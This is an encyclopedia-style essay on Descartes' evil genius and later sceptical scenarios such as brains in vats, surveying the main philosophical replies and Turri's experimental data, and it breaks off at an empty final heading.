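# Descartes' evil genius and whether a reasoner can doubt its own knowledge of the world

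## What Descartes' evil genius does, and its modern versions

The evil genius is an imaginary being of enormous power and cunning who spends all his energy deceiving one person. The French philosopher René Descartes (1596–1650) introduced him in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, published in Latin in 1641. "Genius" is an old word for a spirit, and Ian Johnston's 2012 English translation uses "demon" instead. The deceived person seems to see a fire and feel a robe on his shoulders, but the fire, the robe and the shoulders do not exist. Nothing in his experience reveals the deception. Philosophers still use the figure to ask whether anyone knows anything about the world outside their own mind.

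The story has two roles that are easy to confuse. The victim is the one the genius deceives, and the reasoner is whoever thinks about the victim and wonders what follows for their own knowledge. Descartes plays both roles, since he imagines himself as the victim. Philosophers call a story of this kind a sceptical scenario. In such a scenario, everything seems just as it does now, but ordinary beliefs about the world are false or at least fall short of knowledge.

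### How the First Meditation arrives at the genius

Descartes notices that he has accepted many falsehoods since his youth and has built further opinions on them. He wants to discard the whole structure and start again, so that he can establish something lasting in the sciences. He sets aside any opinion he has a reason to doubt, just as if it were plainly false, so he doesn't need to show that it is false. Going through his opinions one by one would take forever, so he examines the sources they came from.

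Most of what Descartes believes came from the senses or through them, and the senses sometimes mislead him about things that are tiny or far away. This gives him reason to distrust a glimpse of something on the horizon, but hardly any reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a piece of paper in his hands. Some mad people are wrong about things that close, and believe that they are kings or have bodies of glass, but he would be as mad as they are if he took them as his model.

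Descartes has often dreamed that he was sitting by the fire in his robe while he lay undressed in bed, and he can find no sure sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. Lex Newman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), finds two doubts in what Descartes writes about dreams. The first is that any given experience, including the present one, might be a dream. The second is that all of them might be, because a dreamer's mind produces his dreams without outside objects and, for all he can tell, produces his waking experiences that way too. Newman grants that the standard reading does not include this second doubt.

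Descartes compares dreams to paintings. A painter who invents a satyr combines parts of real animals, and one who invents something wholly new still needs real colours. Dream images likewise seem to presuppose a few simple things, such as shape, number, size, place and time. The possibility of dreaming therefore casts doubt on physics, astronomy and medicine, which deal with composite objects, but not yet on arithmetic and geometry, because two and three make five whether Descartes is awake or asleep.

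The next step removes those as well. Descartes has long believed that an all-powerful God made him. Such a God could have arranged that there is no earth, no sky and no extended thing, while everything still appears exactly as before. He could also have made Descartes go wrong every time he adds two and three. God's goodness doesn't seem to rule this out, because a good God would presumably not allow occasional deception either, and Descartes knows that he sometimes gets things wrong. Denying that God exists doesn't help. If Descartes owes his existence to fate or chance, then the less power his origin had, the more likely it is that his mind is imperfect enough to err all the time. He therefore concedes that he can raise a doubt about every one of his former beliefs.

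Descartes' doubt is already complete when he introduces the evil genius, which helps him maintain that doubt but adds no new reason for it. His old opinions keep returning by habit, and he admits that they are "still very probable" and much more reasonable to believe than to deny. To counter this habit, he deliberately pretends for a while that they are false, and that sky, air, earth, colours, shapes and sounds are traps set by a malicious deceiver. He keeps only the power to abstain, so even if he can learn nothing true, he can refuse to agree to what is false.

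Some commentators count two deceivers, the deceiving God and the genius. Newman counts one, because both have supreme power and lack goodness. On Newman's reading, the deeper worry is that one's own mind might be faulty, whatever its origin, and the genius is a vivid reminder of that worry. Most modern discussion covers only beliefs about the outside world, not arithmetic.

### Doubt as a method, and Descartes' way out

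Descartes raised these doubts but was not a sceptic. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained that Plato and other ancient writers had already discussed them, and was sorry to see such an original thinker publish "this old stuff". Descartes replied that he had never presented the doubts as new. He said he had to include them, just as a medical writer who wants to explain a cure has to describe the disease (*Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, ed. Jonathan Bennett, 2006).

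Another critic, Pierre Gassendi, asked why Descartes could not have just declared his earlier knowledge uncertain, without inventing a demon. Descartes thought a declaration would change nothing, because people have absorbed their errors since infancy. In a comparison he used elsewhere, which Newman quotes, someone who fears that a few apples in a basket are rotten does best to tip them all out and put back only the sound ones. Descartes also kept the exercise out of practical life. A man who starved because he could not be certain his food was free of poison would rightly count as insane. In his synopsis of the book, Descartes remarks that no one of sound mind ever seriously doubted that there is a world.

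The first belief Descartes recovers is that he exists. Even if the genius deceives him about everything, he must exist to be deceived. Descartes concludes in the Second Meditation that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says it or thinks it; the famous wording "I think, therefore I am" comes from his other works. This certainty covers only the present moment, since a memory of having existed earlier might be part of a dream. It also rests only on thinking. "I am walking, therefore I exist" fails because he might have no legs, but "I seem to be walking, therefore I exist" works. Descartes can therefore also be certain that things seem to him a certain way. Bertrand Russell thought Descartes was entitled only to "there are thoughts", without an "I" that has them. Elliot Samuel Paul, in *Descartes's Method for Achieving Knowledge*, argues that even certainty about one's own thinking doesn't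 come easily, and that Descartes uses radical doubt to make it perfectly clear.

To recover the rest of the world, Descartes turns to God. He argues in the Third Meditation that he could not have the idea of a supremely perfect being unless such a being existed, and that a perfect being would not deceive, since deception always comes from some defect. The Fourth Meditation explains why people still make mistakes. They freely assent to things they don't clearly understand, and the fault is theirs. But nobody can help assenting to what he perceives clearly and distinctly, so a mistake there would be God's fault, and therefore there are none. By the Sixth Meditation, Descartes concludes that material things exist. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected, in a passage included in *The Cartesian Circle*, that this reasoning is circular, because Descartes is sure of God only because he perceives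 God's existence clearly, and sure of his clear perceptions only because God exists. Descartes replied that nobody needs a guarantee for a proof while attending to it. God's honesty matters later, when one merely remembers having seen that something was clear. Newman reports that Descartes scholars mostly reject the charge of plain circularity, but each way of escaping it raises a problem. If the premises about God are immune to the genius, it is hard to see why "two and three make five" is not. If nothing is immune, the doubt should return as soon as one stops attending to the proof. Those who find the proofs of God unconvincing still need another answer to the genius.

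### Other victims

Later philosophers have mostly replaced the evil genius with a machine. In *Could We be Brains in a Vat?* (1984), Peter Smith gives the familiar version, in which a mad scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank of nutrients and wires its nerve endings to an apparatus that feeds it deceptive stimuli. The brain's experiences are just like those of someone walking outdoors. For many purposes this story is equivalent to Descartes', but the two differ in what physical things exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, Descartes' victim is a bodiless mind and there is no physical world. A brain in a vat is itself physical, and there may be other physical things, such as trees, outside the laboratory.

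The American philosopher Hilary Putnam altered the story in 1981. In his version, all thinking beings have always been brains in vats, and a powerful computer links them to one another. There is no scientist, and nobody wrote the computer's program. An earlier version of *Skepticism and Content Externalism* adds that the arrangement came about completely at random. Lance Hickey, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, points out that if there were a scientist, a brain could pick up words from him and so might come to talk about real trees indirectly. Putnam rules this out because he wants to argue that a lifelong brain in a vat could not even think that it is one.

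Hickey credits the British philosopher Crispin Wright with the case of a person whose brain was removed last night and connected to a computer. Wright holds that Putnam's argument does not apply to this person, who learned the word "tree" among real trees before the operation.

The last variant concerns the past. Early in the Second Meditation, Descartes supposes that nothing his "lying memory" represents ever existed. This would be true of a being that came into existence a moment ago with apparent memories of a childhood. It need not be in a vat, and might be standing in an ordinary kitchen with a real kettle in front of it. It could have exactly the same apparent memories as the recent victim, though only the recent victim actually had a childhood.

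| Victim | What it has had contact with | Its apparent memories of an ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Bodiless mind with no physical world | The deceiver, who causes all its experiences | Match nothing that happened |
| Lifelong brain in a vat, Putnam's version | A computer's signals and, through the computer, other brains | Match nothing that happened |
| Lifelong brain in a vat with a scientist | A computer's signals, perhaps also the scientist's words | Match nothing that happened |
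| Recent victim | Trees, tables and people until its capture, then a computer's signals | Mostly accurate up to the capture |
| Being created a moment ago | At most whatever has been around it since it came into existence | Match nothing that happened |

All five cases could feel the same from the inside at this moment. But they are very different for a philosopher who holds that nobody can think about trees without some past contact with trees, however indirect. An argument that works for Putnam's brains may not work for the brain removed last night.

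### Knowledge, error, ignorance and content

Philosophers discuss these victims mostly in terms of knowledge, error, ignorance and content. To know something is, roughly, to believe it, to be right, and to have good enough grounds. A woman who looks out of her window at a downpour knows that it is raining. Error is false belief. Her neighbour, who last looked out an hour ago and thinks that the street is dry, is in error. Ignorance is the lack of knowledge, whatever the cause. Her brother, who has been in the cellar all day and has no view about the weather, is ignorant of it. The content of a thought is its subject and what the person thinks about that subject, and it determines what would make the thought true. The woman thinks that it is raining in her street, so rain in the next town would not make her thought true.

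Anyone who is in error about the rain is also ignorant of it, but people can be ignorant without being in error. Suppose the brother in the cellar always assumes that it is raining, and today he is right. He still doesn't know that it is raining, because he would have believed the same thing under a clear sky. The recent victim can be in the same position. Suppose its computer gives it the experience of rain over its home town while rain happens to be falling there. The victim's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the computer would have produced the same experience in a drought.

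The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected that philosophers should not pretend to doubt what they do not doubt in their hearts. An older version of *Descartes' Epistemology* answers this objection by distinguishing doubts that destroy a belief from doubts that destroy only its justification. Descartes needs the second kind. He can still believe that he is awake, and may well be right, but lack the justification he needs to know it.

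How much ignorance this amounts to depends on what grounds are good enough for knowledge. In a letter of 1640, Descartes reserves the word "knowledge" for a conviction based on a reason too strong for any other reason ever to shake. By that standard, an atheist who follows a geometric proof and sees clearly that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles does not know it, because he cannot rule out being wrong about things that seem evident to him. Descartes grants that the atheist is clearly aware of the theorem, which most people would call knowing it. Some of the ignorance in the First Meditation is therefore ignorance only by this unusually strict standard, and a reasoner could accept it without giving up much of what they ordinarily claim to know.

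To be wrong about the rain, a being must have a thought about it, such as that it is raining or that it is dry. A pebble has no such thoughts, so it is ignorant of the weather without being wrong about it. The genius's victim might likewise fail to know about the outside world either because its thoughts about that world are false or because it has none. People who tell the story usually assume the first. But if Descartes is awake beside his fire and the paper really is in his hands, he has thoughts about the world and they are true, so any ignorance the genius causes in him must be compatible with his being right.

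## From the victim's ignorance to one's own

A reasoner moves from thinking about the evil genius to doubting their own knowledge in two steps. In the first, they judge only the victim, from outside. Suppose the genius created a man in an empty void a moment ago and makes him believe that he is at home by the fire, writing a book. The man is deluded about his surroundings and ignorant of them.

The reasoner then compares the victim's position with their own. They also seem to be sitting in a room, and they look for evidence that they are not being deceived as he is. The warmth of the fire and their memory of breakfast don't help, because he feels the same warmth and has a memory just like theirs. The reasoner still believes that the fire is real, and may well be right. But if they have no evidence that their situation differs from the victim's, it is hard to see how they know that it does.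 They fear that they lack knowledge of the world even if their beliefs about it are true.

The reasoner's inability to tell their own situation from the victim's is alarming only because they have already judged that the victim knows nothing about the world. Being unable to tell two situations apart is often harmless. A hotel guest who wakes in the dark and can't tell whether she is in room 12 or the identical room 14 still knows that there is a bed under her, because she would know it in either room. The transcendental replies dispute the judgement about the victim. Other replies accept that the victim is deluded and ignorant, but deny that the reasoner has to share his ignorance.

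*Brains in Vats?* (2017) argues that many details of the brain-in-a-vat story do not explain why the victim is ignorant. A brain given a pair of hands, or a whole body, would be about as ignorant as before. Being wired to a computer does not in itself cause the ignorance either. If a well-informed and kindly scientist used the computer to reliably give the brain true beliefs, the brain could arguably know that there is a tree next to the house. The victim is ignorant because its beliefs may be false, or may come from a process that would produce them whether or not they were true.

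### Two exact versions

The closure principle says that anyone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails a second, knows the second. Someone who knows that a bird is a canary, and knows that no canary is a goldfinch, knows that it is not a goldfinch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this principle to argue as follows:

1. I know that if I have a body, I am not a brain in a vat.
2. So, by the closure principle, if I know that I have a body, I know that I am not a brain in a vat.
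3. I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat.
4. So I do not know that I have a body.

"Brain in a vat" has to mean a brain without the rest of a body. John Searle once joked that everyone is a brain in a vat, the vat being the skull, and in that sense having a body would not rule out being a brain in a vat. The usual defence of the third line is that a person would have the same experiences, and so the same evidence, in or out of a vat.

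The underdetermination argument starts from the evidence itself:

1. If my evidence supports "I have a body" no better than it supports some incompatible hypothesis, I do not know that I have a body.
2. "I am a brain in a vat" is incompatible with "I have a body".
3. My evidence supports "I have a body" no better than it supports "I am a brain in a vat".
4. So I do not know that I have a body.

Peter Murphy (2013), in *The Defect in Effective Skeptical Scenarios*, states the third line in terms of explanation, saying that the vat would explain my experiences just as well as a body would. Philosophers who think the ordinary world is more probable, or explains experience better, deny that line.

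The closure argument requires that knowledge carries over from one proposition to another that it entails, and that the reasoner has noticed the entailment. It therefore doesn't apply to a small child who knows where her feet are but has never heard of vats. The argument doesn't require the evidence to be evenly balanced. Balanced evidence is the usual reason for saying that I don't know I am outside the vat, but a sceptic could give another, for instance that I would believe I was outside it even if I weren't.

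The underdetermination argument depends on the balance, but it needs no principle that carries knowledge from one proposition to another. Its two hypotheses only have to be incompatible, even if the reasoner hasn't noticed that they are. Its weakness is the opening principle, which *Brains in Vats?* treats as a substantial claim that a philosopher may reasonably dispute. For example, a philosopher could hold that I know I am talking to you even though I can't rule out that I am talking to your identical twin.

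A philosopher who answers the sceptic by giving up the closure principle still faces the underdetermination argument. Showing that the evidence favours my having a body answers that argument and also removes the usual support for saying that I don't know I am outside the vat.

### Does the victim have to be wrong?

Both arguments use a belief that is false in the scenario. Murphy thinks that the example is misleading, because it suggests that the scenario works by showing how one's beliefs might be false. If one were a brain in a vat, the belief that there is a chair in the room could still be true, because the laboratory may well have chairs. Most beliefs about the outside world could also be true in the vat, yet the thought of the vat casts doubt on them too.

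A victim's belief can even be true by luck, as when the captive seems to see rain at home while it really is raining there. In Murphy's example, a deceiver too busy to supervise his victim programs a week of experiences in advance. The victim seems to be talking to his best friend and infers that someone is in the room, which happens to be true because the janitor has just come in to empty the bins. Anyone who suspects they might be in the victim's position has the familiar sceptical worry. Murphy concludes that a scenario is disturbing because the victim's belief falls short of knowledge, and that being false is only one way a belief can do so.

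He adds two reasons. First, an explanation on which a computer causes my experiences is simpler if it doesn't also have to include facts that would make my beliefs false. Second, some beliefs couldn't be false in any scenario. Suppose Mary correctly adds up her restaurant bill and gets 18.67. No deceiver can make those numbers add up to something else, but Mary can still worry that her way of adding is unreliable.

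Tim Kraft, in *Scepticism, Infallibilism, Fallibilism*, comes to the same view from a different problem. Fallibilists hold that people can know things on grounds that do not guarantee truth. They can therefore agree that nobody can conclusively rule out being a brain in a vat, and still say they know they have bodies. So the sceptic seems either to demand too much, by requiring grounds that guarantee truth, or to say nothing that a fallibilist would deny.

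Kraft solves this by distinguishing the claim that each belief could be false from the claim that they could all be false at once. A fallibilist accepts the first, while the sceptic raises the second as a possibility. The second doesn't follow from the first, just as the fact that each ticket in a raffle could lose doesn't imply that they could all lose together.

"Go wrong" cannot mean "are false", however, because nobody with ordinary beliefs could be wrong about everything. If someone believes that there are more than a hundred tigers and also that there are fewer than a million, at least one of these beliefs is true however many tigers there are, even if there are none. The genius cannot make both false, but he can ensure that neither is knowledge. Kraft therefore treats sceptical scenarios as possibilities of ignorance. He argues that a person has to take seriously a possibility of ignorance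 about everything at once, even if they may disregard many smaller ones. If he is right, the sceptic doesn't have to demand infallible grounds.

Murphy works out a drawback of this reading. If the busy deceiver's victim may have a chair in his room, then "there is a chair in my room" does not entail that I am not that victim, but "I know that there is a chair in my room" does. Putting this into the closure argument changes its conclusion to "I do not know that I know that there is a chair in my room". The underdetermination argument's conclusion changes in the same way, because the hypothesis that competes with the busy deceiver is now that my belief about the chair is well enough grounded to be knowledge.

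To get back to ignorance about the chair, the sceptic would have to add that people know something only if they know that they know it. This is called the KK principle, and Murphy thinks the prevailing view is that it is false. A toddler can know where the biscuits are without having any views about knowledge. Murphy also argues that the ignorance reading commits the sceptic to the KK principle directly, without either argument. If I must rule out every situation in which I fail to know about the chair, I must know that I am not failing to know about it, which amounts to knowing that I know. Defenders of the reading answer that the KK principle is no less plausible than the closure principle, which many opponents of scepticism accept.

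The sceptic can also avoid Murphy's result for chairs by changing the scenario to "I am a brain in a vat and there is no chair in my room". A chair in the room rules that out, so the closure argument works as before, though it needs a new scenario for every belief. This change won't help against Mary's arithmetic. Both arguments work as stated for "I have a body".

### Moore's hands

The English philosopher G. E. Moore made the best-known rejection of these arguments. In a 1939 lecture, he held up one hand and said that he knew it was there, did the same with the other, and concluded that at least two things exist outside the mind. In *Skepticism*, Daniel Massey explains why this argument is more serious than it looks. Moore accepted that some doubts need an answer. If the light was dim and someone suspected him of holding up a small statue, he could step closer or let them touch the hand.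 But he thought that doubts the sceptic had designed so that no test could settle them were different, and that he could know he had hands without proving he was awake.

Moore had another reply, which does not depend on his example of hands. Anyone faced with an argument for scepticism can either accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises, which are debatable philosophical claims about experience, evidence and certainty. Discussing Bertrand Russell's argument about a pencil, Moore found it more certain that he knew the pencil existed than that all of Russell's premises were true. He could therefore reasonably conclude that at least one premise was false, even before finding out which.

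This means running the closure argument backwards. I know that I have a body, and having a body rules out being a brain in a vat, so I know that I am not one. The premise I reject is that I do not know I am outside the vat. Adam Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, defends something close to this with a parody: if this is the twenty-first century, the year is after 1999; the year is not after 1999; so this is not the twenty-first century. Nobody accepts that argument, because its second premise is obviously false. Leite asks why anyone starting from everyday beliefs should treat "I do not know that no evil demon is deceiving me" any differently, when they also believe, for good reasons, that there are no evil demons.

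Many philosophers are unpersuaded. Massey reports Barry Stroud's objection that ordinary people do expect a knower to eliminate alternatives. A woman who says that the yellow bird outside her window is a canary, and then admits that it might be a goldfinch, has in effect withdrawn her claim to know. If Moore admits that he can't exclude dreaming, he seems to be in the same position. Moore could answer that a goldfinch is a realistic possibility in a garden, whereas nothing suggests that he is dreaming. But this justifies treating the two cases differently only if he is entitled to rely on what he knows about gardens and dreams.

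It also looks circular to learn that one is not in a vat from the fact that one has a body, but Leite denies that the circle is vicious. He grants that I can't know about my body unless I know that no demon is deceiving me, and that I can't know that without knowing other things about the world. He gives the example of knowing that he is on his university's graduate faculty and that he may sit on doctoral committees there. Since he knows that being on the faculty brings this right, he can hardly know either fact without knowing the other, and nobody finds this troubling. There would be a problem only if he had to know one of them first, and the closure principle doesn't require any order. The sceptic needs an additional principle, that I must establish that there is no demon before I may rely on anything else. Leite thinks that ordinary practice contains no such rule.

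The philosopher Crispin Wright reaches a more mixed verdict in *So Was Moore Basically Right* (2025). He takes up a suggestion in Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes, published as *On Certainty*, that all enquiry rests on presuppositions that are not results of enquiry. If knowing something means having established it by investigation, nobody knows these presuppositions. Wright thinks the sceptic is right about this but draws the wrong conclusion, because the point shows what knowledge is like without taking any of it away.

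Moore's comparison of certainties gives a reasoner good grounds for thinking that the sceptical argument contains a mistake somewhere, but it does not explain how they know that they have a body, which was their question.

### Giving up closure

The American philosophers Fred Dretske (1970) and Robert Nozick (1981) tried to answer that question by rejecting the closure principle. They could then accept the sceptic's claim that nobody knows they are outside the vat, but deny that this prevents people from knowing they have bodies.

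In *Skeptical appeal*, John Turri adapts an example from Dretske. Zoe goes to the zoo, sees a large spotted cat in the enclosure marked "Jaguar", and knows that it is a jaguar. But zoos sometimes make substitutions, and many people feel that Zoe doesn't know the animal isn't a leopard that looks just like a jaguar, since she has done nothing to check. If both judgments are right, Zoe doesn't know something that she can see follows from what she knows.

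Nozick held that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false, a condition now called sensitivity. My belief that I have a body meets this condition. If I had no body, I would most likely have died or never been born, and so would not believe anything. My belief that I am not a brain in a vat does not meet it, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. Since a belief can be sensitive while something it entails is not, on Nozick's account a person can know one thing without knowing everything it entails.

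But people can know things without meeting Nozick's condition. Leite adapts a counterexample from the British philosopher Timothy Williamson. You are looking at a twenty-foot pole and can see that it is more than ten feet tall. The pole is made of two sections that could easily separate, and the lower one is nine and a half feet tall. You are poor at judging heights, so if only that section were standing, you would still think it was more than ten feet tall. Your belief is therefore not sensitive, but you still know that the twenty-foot pole is more than ten feet tall.

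That leaves the feeling about Zoe without Nozick's explanation. Most philosophers are unwilling to give up the closure principle for the sake of a feeling, because deducing things from what one knows is an ordinary way of learning more. Giving it up also means having to say things like "I know that I have a body, but for all I know I am a brain without one", which sounds very much like a contradiction.

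*Brains in Vats?* tries to make this easier to accept with a comparison. Someone can know that two is not greater than three without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is true. In the same way, someone might know that they have hands without knowing whether they are in a vat. But anyone can see that having a body rules out being a brain without one, while nobody can see at a glance that the fact about two and three settles Goldbach's conjecture. Even if Dretske and Nozick are right about closure, they have not yet addressed balanced evidence.

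### Different conversations, different standards

Contextualists keep the closure principle and say that the standards for using the word "know" vary between conversations. Massey illustrates the idea with a baby elephant, which is big compared with a dog and small compared with its mother. Someone who calls it big in a conversation about the first comparison doesn't contradict someone who calls it small in a conversation about the second.

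David Lewis, the American philosopher whose version Massey describes, held that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every alternative except those that the people talking may properly ignore. Two neighbours discussing whether their drinking water is safe must consider lead, but they may ignore the possibility that aliens are tampering with it. Under one of Lewis's rules, however, no one in a conversation may ignore a possibility that another participant believes. If someone who believes that aliens are tampering with the water joins them, the neighbours may no longer be able to say truly that they know it is safe, even if they could five minutes earlier.

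In his 1995 version, Keith DeRose explains how a sceptic changes the standard for knowledge. On his account, saying that someone does or does not know something tends to raise the standard until only a sensitive belief can meet it. My belief that I am not a brain in a vat is not sensitive. So when the sceptic says that I don't know it, the sceptic is right, and by the same high standard I don't know that I have a body either. By the lower everyday standard, I know both. DeRose therefore rejects the premise that I don't know I am outside the vat, but only as a claim about everyday knowledge.

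Contextualism explains rather well why the sceptical argument seems convincing in a seminar and ridiculous afterwards. But it offers little comfort to a reasoner while they are wondering about the genius, because the high standard is then in force. DeRose and Lewis both have to agree that the reasoner does not know they have a body. They can add only that the reasoner will be able to say "I know" truly once they stop thinking about the genius.

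It is also unclear how relaxed a standard for knowledge would have to be if the evidence is balanced. A lower standard helps when the evidence moderately favours a belief, but the complaint here is that the evidence does not favour having a body over being a brain in a vat at all. Lewis can answer that the evidence does not have to outweigh a possibility that people may properly ignore, but he then has to explain why ignoring the vat is proper and not merely convenient.

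### Whether the victim has the same evidence

Williamson denies that the evidence is balanced. As Kraft summarises his view, a person's evidence consists of everything they know. If I know that there is a red apple on the table, that fact is part of my evidence. The victim has an experience just like mine but does not know this, since there is no apple. His evidence is at most that there seems to be an apple. So he and I have different evidence, and mine rules out his situation. John McDowell reaches a similar result by holding that seeing an apple gives a person something that hallucinating one does not.

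Philosophers widely and uncritically assume otherwise, as Turri notes in *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology*. They take a deceived brain in a vat to be just as justified in its beliefs as an ordinary person. The assumption is natural because the victim would insist that he could see the apple, but Leite shows that this insistence proves less than it seems to. Imagine a man who slurs his words when drunk but is then firmly convinced that he doesn't. He takes himself to have all the evidence of clear speech that he has when sober. Nobody concludes from this that he has no evidence of speaking clearly when he is sober. Perhaps the victim is likewise unable to detect that he is in the bad situation, while someone in the good situation has perfectly good evidence of being in it.

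A sceptic may object that just considering the demon ought to limit what counts as evidence. Leite discusses a proposal of this kind by Ram Neta, which says that once people consider a hypothesis that implies they lack some piece of knowledge, they may use only the evidence they would have whether or not the hypothesis is true. Leite tests this rule on the suggestion that George W. Bush is a woman carrying out an enormous deception. Bush married Laura Bush in Texas, which did not then perform same-sex marriages, but under Neta's rule this would stop being evidence against the suggestion as soon as somebody made it. Leite finds that absurd. People should set such facts aside if they have some reason to take the hypothesis seriously, and there is no reason to take the demon seriously.

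The reply succeeds against the claim that the victim's evidence and everyone else's must be the same. It is less satisfying for a reasoner who wants to know which evidence they have. Williamson can tell them that if they know there is a fire, the fire is part of their evidence and the genius is excluded, but they were hoping to find out whether they know there is a fire. The sober man can ask a friend or listen to a recording, but the genius could have invented anyone the reasoner asks. Leite would say they shouldn't need to ask, because they have no reason yet to stop relying on the fire. Whether he is right depends on whether a mere possibility can be such a reason.

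In *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, Mona Simion (2024) opposes scepticism but argues that Moorean replies to it, including Williamson's, either concede too much to the sceptic or fail to explain why sceptical arguments seem reasonable. She instead diagnoses the typical sceptic as resisting evidence they already have.

### Why the arguments persuade

Turri looked for a psychological explanation of why sceptical arguments seem reasonable. He suspected that people are less willing to credit someone with knowledge when a belief comes from inference rather than from looking, and especially unwilling when the inferred belief is that something is *not* the case. "I am not a brain in a vat" denies something, and it seems to rest on inference because no one can settle it by looking.

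In his first experiment, 607 people in the United States each read one short story online. In half of the stories, Maxwell has parked in space C8 that morning. His assistant asks whether the car is still there and remarks that cars do get stolen. Maxwell either looks out of the window or just thinks for a moment, then answers either that his car is in C8 or that it hasn't been stolen. In the other stories, Michelle has visited the zoo every day for ten years and has always found a jaguar in the big-cat exhibit. She is either looking at the animal or at home with a sprained ankle, and she thinks, correctly, either that today's animal is a jaguar or that it is not a leopard. Participants then chose whether the character "knows" or "only believes" this. Their answers did not differ significantly between the two characters. The table gives the percentage who chose "only believes".

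| How the character formed the belief | Belief that something is the case | Belief that something is not the case |
|---|---|---|
| By looking | 20.9% | 27.3% |
| By inference | 42.6% | 71% |

The difference between 20.9% and 27.3% was not statistically significant. Participants counted negative inferred beliefs as knowledge far less often than positive ones, and the negative inferred beliefs were the only group for which a clear majority denied knowledge.

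This could still mean that the sceptic has found a particularly awkward possibility, such as a leopard that resembles a jaguar. To test this, Turri ran a second experiment with 305 new participants. Michelle was still at home, but some participants read about a zoo where the animal had *never* been a jaguar. When she inferred from this record that today's animal was not a jaguar, 71.8% said that she only believed it. When the animal had always been a jaguar and she inferred that it was not a leopard, 66.7% said the same, and the difference was not significant. When she inferred that it was a jaguar, the figure was 53%. Participants were no less willing to say she knew that the animal was not the sceptic's lookalike than to say she knew a routine negative claim.

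Turri concludes that the classic argument owes much of its force to this bias. His data support this conclusion for the closure argument, whose crucial premise concerns a negative belief. The underdetermination argument compares two hypotheses and doesn't depend on whether anyone knows a negative, so its appeal needs another explanation. Turri also used stories about cars and cats and did not ask anyone about brains in vats. Finally, a bias against negative inferences would not show that Michelle knows, since the 71% might be right whatever the reason for their answer.

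### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers mostly resist the sceptical conclusion. In October and November 2020, 1,785 of them, 23% of those invited, completed an online survey. When asked about the external world, 79.5% accepted or leaned towards non-sceptical realism, the view that there is a world outside the mind and that people know about it. 6.6% favoured idealism, the view that reality is in some way mental, and 5.4% favoured scepticism.

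They agreed much less about what is wrong with the sceptic's argument. About 930 answered a question about which response to it is strongest, and they could choose more than one response.

| Type of response | Basic idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Practical considerations justify ordinary beliefs or make the doubt idle | 22.8% |
| Abductive | An ordinary world is the best explanation of experience | 22.1% |
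| Epistemic externalist | Knowledge can depend on facts, such as the reliability of eyesight, that the knower need not be able to prove | 18.9% |
| Dogmatist | Experience justifies belief directly, without prior proof that there is no deceiver | 13.4% |
| Contextualist | The standards for "know" vary with the conversation | 10.7% |
| Semantic externalist | What words and thoughts are about depends on the thinker's surroundings | 8.4% |
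| Other | | 17.2% |

Philosophers often accept a theory without thinking it provides the best answer to the sceptic. In the same survey, 54.6% favoured contextualism about knowledge claims, five times the share that chose it as the strongest response. Similarly, 58.1% favoured externalism about mental content, the view behind Putnam's argument about brains in vats, but only 8.4% thought the semantic externalist response was the strongest.

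## How pessimistic a reasoner can become before the doubt undercuts itself

A reasoner who considers the evil genius might conclude that they are not certain there is a fire in front of them. They might also conclude that they do not know it, that they have no good reason to believe it, or that they are probably wrong about it. Each conclusion is more pessimistic than the last, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. The story of the genius supports only the loss of certainty, and each further step needs an assumption that the story doesn't supply.

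### What each conclusion takes for granted

A reasoner loses certainty about a fire as soon as it accepts that the genius could produce the same experience without one, because the experience then does not guarantee a fire. Fallibilists already accept this, so a reasoner who doubts no further has lost almost nothing.

To conclude "I do not know", a reasoner needs a premise about knowledge, such as the closure principle or the principle behind the underdetermination argument. Even this conclusion is fairly mild, because it leaves room for well-supported belief. For example, someone with one ticket in a huge lottery may say she doesn't know it will lose, although she has an excellent reason to believe it will.

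A more pessimistic sceptic claims that I have no good reason for my ordinary beliefs about the world, not just that they fall short of knowledge. Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, sets out what this sceptic must assume. First, my basic evidence about the world consists only of how things appear to me. Second, these appearances favour neither the ordinary world nor the vat, which is true if both hypotheses predict them equally well. Third, neither hypothesis is more worthy of belief before the evidence comes in. The sceptic also needs a closure principle for justification instead of the one for knowledge. Dretske and Nozick denied closure for knowledge, but Rinard points out that denying it for justification is much less common and plausible.

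The assumption that the two hypotheses start out equally plausible is easy to miss. Without it, the fact that the victim has the same experiences as I do proves little. Leite observes that evidence can be good even if I would have had the same evidence had I been wrong. For example, a printed timetable gives me good reason to believe that the train leaves at nine, even though it would look the same if the railway had changed the time an hour ago.

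The claim "I am probably wrong" needs still more support. If the ordinary world and the vat start out equally probable and the evidence favours neither, they remain equally probable. A sceptic could try to make error more likely by counting scenarios, giving the vat, the genius and an endless dream each as much probability as the ordinary world. But then the answer depends on how one divides up the scenarios, because the ordinary world also comes in many versions.

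Counting victims works better, provided that they exist. In 2004 the American philosopher Adam Elga proposed a rule for anyone who is confident that the world contains several individuals in states they cannot tell apart from their own. Such a person should consider themselves equally likely to be any of those individuals. If I were sure that someone had made nine indistinguishable duplicates of me last night, I should think it 90% likely that I am a duplicate.

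Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept this rule as reasonable but deny that Elga proved it. In his proof, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, they let only Al wake up, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate. Elga argued that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 10%, and he derived the equal split between being Al and being the duplicate from that. But suppose that Al, before taking into account that only one of them wakes, would have been 90% sure of being Al. Then on waking he should raise the probability of heads to 50%, and he can do so without inconsistency. The probability stays at 10% only if he started with the equal split that Elga wanted to prove.

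The rule covers only individuals in the same world. Elga thought that extending it across different possible worlds would be absurd, because some worlds are much more plausible than others. The genius's victims are imaginary, and imagining more of them doesn't make it likely that I am one.

### What a look at a hand can rule out

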